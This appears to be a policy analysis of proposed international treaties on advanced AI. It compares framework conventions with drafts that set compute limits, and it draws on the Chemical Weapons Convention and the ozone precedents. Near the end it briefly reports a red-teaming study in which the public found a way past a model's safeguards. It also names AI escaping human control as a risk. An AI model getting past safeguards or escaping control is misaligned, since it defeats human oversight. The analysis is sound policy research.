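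They think states could already agree on some prohibitions, such as bans on developing highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could easily misuse. As evidence of common ground, they cite two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, which support AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy".

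That evidence is thin, because a government can endorse the phrase without agreeing on which systems fail the test. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on long-range planning would need a precise limit before any country with a large AI industry accepted it. For the duties that matter most, the hybrid would bring back the argument about definitions that a framework convention is supposed to postpone. It looks more workable for duties that need no threshold, such as warning other governments about serious incidents or naming an official they can call.

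The proposal also includes a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. The list would not be exhaustive, since new problems will come up. It would help counter a common delaying tactic, which is to argue that negotiators have no mandate to discuss a topic. One delegation argued this about halons during the 1987 ozone negotiations, and a list in the treaty would have settled the question.

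A duty to negotiate does not oblige anyone to agree. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had a duty to negotiate on chemical weapons, and the resulting treaty took two decades. The negotiators of the pandemic annex had a deadline in addition to this duty, but they missed it.

Villalobos and Maas would also add economic incentives to the treaty. Members could open their markets only to countries that follow the treaty's standards on managing risk. Or the treaty could reserve certain benefits of AI for countries that comply, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers help with civilian nuclear technology to states that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. They hope that even countries outside the treaty would then follow its standards, as foreign companies often follow European Union rules to sell in the EU.

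### Better rules later, or none in time

One reason to postpone detailed rules is that early ones rest on poor knowledge. Villalobos and Maas refer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can steer a new technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they understand the effects, the technology has become hard to change.

A framework convention would let states start early and learn before they write the technical rules. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester pointed out in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (December 2006) that framework conventions often contain quite elaborate duties on research, reporting and exchanging information, even when they contain few others. An AI convention could require governments to share the results of safety tests years before it limited any model.

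AI may change faster than states can write protocols, though. The UN biodiversity convention entered into force in December 1993. Its Cartagena Protocol, on moving genetically modified organisms across borders, followed in 2003, ten years after the convention. Its Nagoya Protocol, on access to genetic resources and sharing the profits from them, followed in 2014, twenty-one years after the convention. If an AI convention entered into force in 2029 and its protocols took as long, the first would apply in 2039 and the second in 2050.

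States spent most of that time reaching agreement. They adopted the Cartagena text in 2000 and the Nagoya text in 2010, and each then took about four years to enter into force. The biodiversity convention required its parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms, and that protocol came first. This gives some support to listing protocols in an AI convention, although ten years would still be far too slow.

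The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is no more encouraging. It entered into force in 2005, and its only protocol, on smuggling and other illicit trade, followed in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, entered into force a few months after the ozone convention. The plan from Cass-Beggs and colleagues needs a timetable close to the ozone one, because it calls for quick agreement on principles among all states and equally quick action on safety among the main states.

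### Minimum duties and maximum duties

States have a poor record of amending treaties, so a detailed AI agreement written in a hurry might lock in its rules for decades. Villalobos and Maas consider this a strong argument for a framework. General duties need less updating, and they usually set a minimum that governments can exceed. The tobacco convention, for example, lists tax increases among the measures that parties "may" take to reduce smoking, and leaves them free to do more.

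Uruguay successfully defended its strict rules on cigarette packets against a tobacco company before an international tribunal, and the tobacco convention was important in its defence. A framework convention can therefore be useful before it has any protocols, at least to a government that already wants to act.

Other governments may do only what the minimum requires and delay further measures, as Villalobos and Maas concede. Something like this happened with climate change, where the countries with Kyoto targets met them but world emissions still rose. An AI developer could also resist a stricter national law by pointing out that it already met the international standard.

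The second outcome is more likely for AI than for smoking. Heavy cigarette taxes make a country's own people healthier whatever its neighbours do, but a country that restrains its frontier AI developers may fall behind a rival, so it has less reason to go beyond what the treaty requires.

The argument about amendment is also weaker than it looks because, as Matz-Lück warned, protocols are not inherently more flexible than other treaties. A fixed compute threshold would become outdated as quickly in a protocol as in a stand-alone treaty, and either could put the threshold in an annex that the parties can change by vote.

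### One treaty for rival blocs

Villalobos and Maas fear that, without a broad convention, two separate AI treaties will emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded might then form their own regime, probably around China, with strict duties to share AI's benefits and reduce its risks. A framework convention could bring both groups together by including general commitments on each subject and leaving the specifics to protocols.

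A framework convention on advanced AI is plausible. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union called for international cooperation on AI risks. Villalobos and Maas also cite the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which NATO and Soviet-bloc countries negotiated during the Cold War.

But Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that states may ratify a vague convention and then refuse the protocols that would give it substance. In November 2026, for example, the CCW's members could not commit to a protocol on autonomous weapons, mainly because three of them opposed it. Canada joined the biodiversity convention but has stayed out of its Cartagena Protocol, and the United States never ratified even the convention. Both countries are big exporters of genetically modified crops.

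If the American group ratified only a safety protocol and the Chinese group ratified only one on sharing benefits, the blocs would be as divided as before. They would share a secretariat, and their yearly meetings would have some value, but no country would have a duty towards the other side that it had not been willing to accept anyway.

A treaty could guard against this by linking the two subjects, much as the Pandemic Agreement links virus sharing to vaccine sharing. Countries might receive computing power under the benefits protocol only if they also joined the safety protocol. Such a package would be harder to negotiate, but a government would lose something by refusing half of it.

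### Stalemates and empty institutions

Villalobos and Maas report a more basic objection from Matz-Lück. If states need a framework convention, they have probably already failed to agree on specific duties, so negotiating the protocols will be long and difficult too.

In the UN's talks on business and human rights, governments have struggled for years to agree on a treaty about abuses by companies. A Völkerrechtsblog article recommends a framework agreement because the conditions for adopting an ordinary treaty seem to be lacking, but it is unclear why those conditions would be any better when governments later negotiated the protocols.

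The ozone case is the main evidence on the other side, since negotiators went from deadlock to a protocol in two and a half years. A similar outcome depends on whether the cause of the deadlock is likely to go away. Scientists can reduce disagreement about how dangerous something is, but they can do little about a government that understands the danger and prefers to keep its advantage. Such a government may also have more to lose by the time the protocol is ready.

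Governments probably disagree about AI partly because many do not know how to judge the risks, and more research might bring them closer together. But the countries with leading developers also have commercial and military reasons to avoid limits, and those reasons are likely to get stronger as the models improve.

The long delays under other framework conventions also do not prove that the framework approach causes delay. States tend to choose frameworks for difficult subjects, so the protocols would probably have been slow under any design. Villalobos and Maas note that treaties on weapons of mass destruction often have stronger mechanisms in their main text, such as the inspections in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But the United States and the Soviet Union had the will to write a strong treaty in 1968 because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and no choice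 of format could have created that will.

Another danger is that governments adopt a convention that does nothing. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, wrote in 2020 about "empty institutions", bodies that governments create but give no power to make or carry out policy. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after failing to agree on a forest treaty. Dimitrov argued that such bodies can make matters worse because they hide that negotiations failed and relieve the pressure for real action.

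This differs from Matz-Lück's point because in a stalemate some governments are still trying to get a protocol, while an empty institution suits most of its members as it is. The Council of Europe's AI convention looks closer to an empty institution than the ozone convention did, because its conference can do little except discuss and recommend. The Canadian design would look much the same if states adopted the convention but the safety protocol did not follow soon.

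Villalobos and Maas accept that a weak convention might create an illusion of regulation and crowd out better solutions, but they argue that almost any agreement may be better than leaving large parts of AI unregulated. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is no agreement, but less so if the same diplomats could have spent those years negotiating a narrower treaty among the few countries that host frontier developers.

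### Evidence on enforcement and incentives

In 2022 the health law scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of whether treaties work. They collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect.

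To compare outcomes as different as child labour and foreign investment, the researchers converted them to z-statistics, which divide a measured effect by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). If members of a treaty cut pollution by 4 percentage points more than other countries, and the standard error is 2 points, the z-statistic is 2, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96 for statistical significance. A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero more than how large it is, so a very big study can produce a high z-statistic for a trivial effect.

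The researchers also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

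That conclusion rests on only two treaties, both environmental. According to ABC 17 News, two of the five environmental treaties in the study had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding is a reason to take enforcement seriously, but we can infer little from it about whether sanctions would work in an AI treaty, which raises many of the same problems as a security treaty.

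Villalobos and Maas cite this study as empirical proof that economic incentives make treaties more effective. The study does not quite show that, because rewards were not one of the four features. Trade treaties may succeed because both sides profit from keeping them and can retaliate if the other cheats. Adding a reward to a safety treaty would not necessarily reproduce those conditions. Financial sanctions and the ozone regime's trade restrictions are closer to what Villalobos and Maas have in mind. Expulsion could also work as a penalty, provided membership gave governments something they would miss, such as access to chips or models.

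Two other findings are relevant to the choice between a broad convention and a small one. Treaties seemed to have weaker effects when more countries negotiated them, possibly because consensus among many governments dilutes the text. The trend was only suggestive, but it counts against starting with nearly two hundred states. The studies also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force, and Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. This would support Abbott and colleagues' hope that framework conventions draw reluctant states into a learning process. But governments may sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

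The worst results in the review were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to *more* child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. It is hard to be sure that the treaty caused the harm. Still, an AI convention with vague duties and no penalties would also let governments get credit for signing and then ignore it.

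### Whether anyone is negotiating such a treaty

Scholars have proposed a framework convention for a new technology before. Abbott and colleagues recommended one for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because regulators did not know enough to set limits on exposure or emissions. They wanted a flexible, official process in place before anything went wrong, but states never adopted such a treaty.

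Regulators worked with existing laws on chemicals, food and cosmetics instead. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a technical definition of a nanomaterial, under which at least half of the particles must measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. It revised the wording in 2022, and neither step needed a treaty. The proposal's fate shows that a good legal design achieves little without states to sponsor it. Governments never tried a convention, so it is unknown whether one would have failed.

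As of December 2026, no UN or summit process appears to be negotiating a framework treaty on advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. At the 2024 Seoul summit, countries promised to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks, which could have been a first step toward a technical definition. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without common thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its general declaration.

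The closest thing to a universal forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with a scientific panel. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can discuss cooperation there, but the Dialogue has no mandate to draft a treaty. It also covers only civilian AI, which excludes the military uses that Cass-Beggs and colleagues wanted to address in a protocol.

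Outside experts have not been pressing the Dialogue for a treaty either. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six outcomes, including a declaration on the integrity of information, guidelines for the public sector and a paper on coordinating the various institutions. None is a treaty, and the centre expected even these to take several years. The most relevant is a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. If governments agreed on common tests, they would have part of a technical definition before there was a convention to use it.

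## Draft agreements that define the restricted AI first

Some researchers would instead put the technical definition in the treaty that states sign. Their best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, whose original text combines a ban, lists of chemicals and an inspection system. Several draft agreements on AI have a similar structure, with limits on training compute in place of the chemical lists. But these drafts also leave important matters for later, including some of the numbers and the conditions for lifting the limits.

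### A ban, lists and inspectors in one text

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the CWC defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty allows. The treaty therefore allows chlorine for treating water but bans it in artillery shells.

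The CWC also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check:

- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients, such as the nerve agent sarin. It carries the strictest rules.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses widely, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics.

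A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them. But nobody may use any chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so a gap in the lists weakens the inspections but not the ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took 12 years to negotiate according to UNODA, and nearly 20 according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text in September 1992. The treaty then needed 65 ratifications and entered into force in April 1997. It now has 193 members, which have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, according to the Arms Control Association. It did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining, or prevent the 2018 poisonings in the English city of Salisbury, for which Britain blames Russia.

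### How the list changed in 2019

The poison used in Salisbury was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the CWC talks. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments wanted to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of poisons. The ban by purpose still made the attack illegal, but no government had to declare Novichoks or the laboratories that made them until the members changed Schedule 1.

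The CWC has a simplified procedure for such changes, which the members used for the first time in this case. The dates come mainly from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the organisation that runs the treaty:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks |
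| 14 December 2018 | The organisation's director-general sends members an evaluation |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends the change |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects within the 90 days allowed, so the change does not pass automatically |
| 27 November 2019 | The full conference adopts the change by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect for every member, without ratification |

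Russia had made a rival proposal covering five groups of chemicals, but the council declined to recommend it. Burundi objected to that decision (CBW Events, 2019), so both proposals went to the conference. In September Russia dropped its most disputed group, and the conference accepted the other four alongside the Western proposal. The conference could have decided by a two-thirds vote if consensus had failed, so Russia had no veto. This probably made a compromise more attractive.

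The change took less than 20 months, which is quick for a treaty with 193 members. But it came 22 years after the CWC entered into force, and only after someone had used the unlisted poison. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that the new entries still omitted another known family of Novichoks. An AI treaty could not go 22 years without revision, and even 20 months would be slow.

### A limit that an inspector can check

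The most detailed AI draft is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. Their treaty would ban such AI, which it defines as any AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector could hardly test for that, so the draft adds limits on training compute:

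| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The government reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The draft also treats anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove what a developer intended, as they would under a ban based on purpose, where proving intent is the difficulty.

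The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The EU and California use their thresholds to choose which developers to supervise, whereas this limit would stop developers from training frontier general-purpose models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above it. Many were free to download, so Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them and restrict only further training.

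Scher and colleagues want the treaty to set numerical limits because members would not trust one another. If a treaty banned "dangerous" training, China could call an American project dangerous, the United States could deny it, and an inspection would not settle the dispute. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

Inspectors can check a compute limit by counting chips and hours. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore evade the reporting rule, but could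 hardly finish training a banned model before the model was out of date. Inspectors would mainly have to find the large clusters, which use a lot of electricity and are often visible from space.

They would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a company answer customers' questions but not train a new model. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

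Even a precise limit may not satisfy governments until they can check it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two countries had negotiated better ways to measure each other's explosions.

### Who could change the numbers

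Under the draft, a technical body would propose changes to the limits, and its director-general could impose urgent ones immediately. An urgent change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to agree on any decision, so either could veto the technical body's changes.

This would be much quicker than the CWC's procedure because only two governments would have to agree. They could also amend the treaty itself. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them, so they would be accepting limits that two foreign governments could tighten at will. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow but leave its membership to negotiation. If relations between the United States and China broke down, neither could get the other's approval to update an obsolete limit.

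Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study. They also leave the precise definition of an AI chip, a full list of chipmaking equipment and many details of monitoring to unwritten annexes. They point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

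### A threshold without a number

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would restrict developers less and leave more to be decided later. The treaty would require a compute threshold but let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set its value and decide how to count operations.

A developer could train a model above the threshold if it gave an institute access to the model's inner workings for testing during development. Auditors would also check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that work on the model paused. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would ban most large training runs in advance.

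Verification is another reason for a threshold. Testers cannot examine every model, so they need a first filter. Cloud companies can report how much computing power each customer uses, but they need to know what level of use to report.

Even people who want a strict treaty disagree on the number. Among the earlier proposals the paper reviews, the lowest threshold at which regulation would begin is 10²¹ operations, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The highest, from the campaign group PauseAI, is 10²⁵, ten thousand times as high. Experts also disagree on whether to count only the computing power used for initial training, or also what is used for later improvements and for answering questions.

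Leaving all this to the institutes would let governments sign sooner, and specialists could revise the number without reopening the treaty. But the proposal does not explain how institutes in different countries would settle a disagreement, and no developer would have to submit to testing until they chose a number. The institutes would also have to decide what makes a risk "unacceptable", which is partly a political question, like how much global warming is dangerous. The proposal is closer to a framework convention than it first appears, because governments would agree on the duties and the kind of measurement but postpone the technical definition.

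### Deciding later when to lift the limits

Any of these treaties would also have to end or loosen eventually, since governments would be giving up large benefits from AI. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), but say the details are open to debate.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a model in eight treaties or pairs of treaties, on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. The United States used such a clause to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, though many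 countries still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

A test for when AI development has become safe enough would be hard to write today. Finke describes a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards. None found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have lifted its limits too early.

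Finke therefore recommends setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. The example assumes that the NATO countries and China sign:

1. The parties accept a cap on training compute, which applies from the start.
2. During the next five years they set up a new organisation, which proposes conditions for raising the cap. These have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
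3. The parties decide whether to accept the conditions. The organisation cannot impose them.
4. If the parties accept, they raise the cap in steps as the conditions are met.
5. If they have not agreed after five years, they can extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

A party could also leave at any time on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters first.

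Finke uses the Vienna Convention as a model but reverses the order of its steps, so that limits are set before the research is done. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to wait.

A government that dislikes limits could then no longer avoid them by stalling, because it would have to observe the cap during the talks. But stalling would work again near the end of the fifth year, because extending the agreement also requires consent. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Its companies could spend the final months buying chips and preparing data.

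The parties could instead keep the cap in place until they agreed on how to lift it, much as the ozone negotiators made the final cut in CFCs automatic unless members voted to stop it. That would remove the reward for stalling near the deadline, but it would let a country with a weak AI industry hold back the leading countries indefinitely. Governments would be less likely to sign, and Finke puts a lot of weight on preserving their freedom to change course.

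### Capable models below the limit

A compute limit could become outdated within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concedes that the case for basing international institutions on compute would be much weaker if methods improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

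Scher and colleagues reply that they set their limit low to leave a margin, and that the technical body would test permitted models and lower the limit when necessary. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose training more efficient. Monitored projects could use only methods on an approved list.

The research ban might slow the trend, but banned research is even harder to define than restricted AI. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but a better way to train a medical model may also work on a general one. Research is also harder to inspect than chips, which can be counted, because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to enforce the ban. It is probably the hardest duty in the draft to verify, but the compute limits would not last long without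 it.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty more simply lets the institutes revise the threshold and add other measures to it. This avoids policing research, but a small team that found a training method that needs much less compute could still train a dangerous model before the institutes lowered the threshold.

Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could do little to advance AI research themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Since then, models have taken over a growing share of the research at leading companies. An agreement reached now would probably also require monitoring how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify than training.

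### Whether governments would sign

The CWC suggests that precise duties do not necessarily deter governments from signing a treaty. According to Lawfare, 130 countries signed it when it opened in January 1993. But negotiators had by then spent at least 12 years on the text. If AI talks took as long and developers kept improving their methods at the present rate, any compute threshold proposed at the start would be useless by the end.

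The CWC also required less of its members. They had to give up a type of weapon, while the chemical industry could keep making nearly all its products. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would stop the leading AI companies from developing better general-purpose models, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. As a last resort, it would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centres in a country that was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

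Their first reply is that governments will want such a treaty once they understand the danger, and will then need a text quickly. This is a reasonable argument for drafting now, but it depends on leaders coming to share the group's view of the risk. The treaty could also start with two governments, which might agree much sooner than the dozens that negotiated the CWC.

Their other reply is to proceed in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and some sharing of information. They would then notify each other before training runs above an agreed size, and only later negotiate a ban. This resembles the principles-first approach, but it introduces a compute threshold early and attaches it to a duty that is easy to meet. The two governments could find out whether they counted operations in the same way before anyone had to stop training a model.
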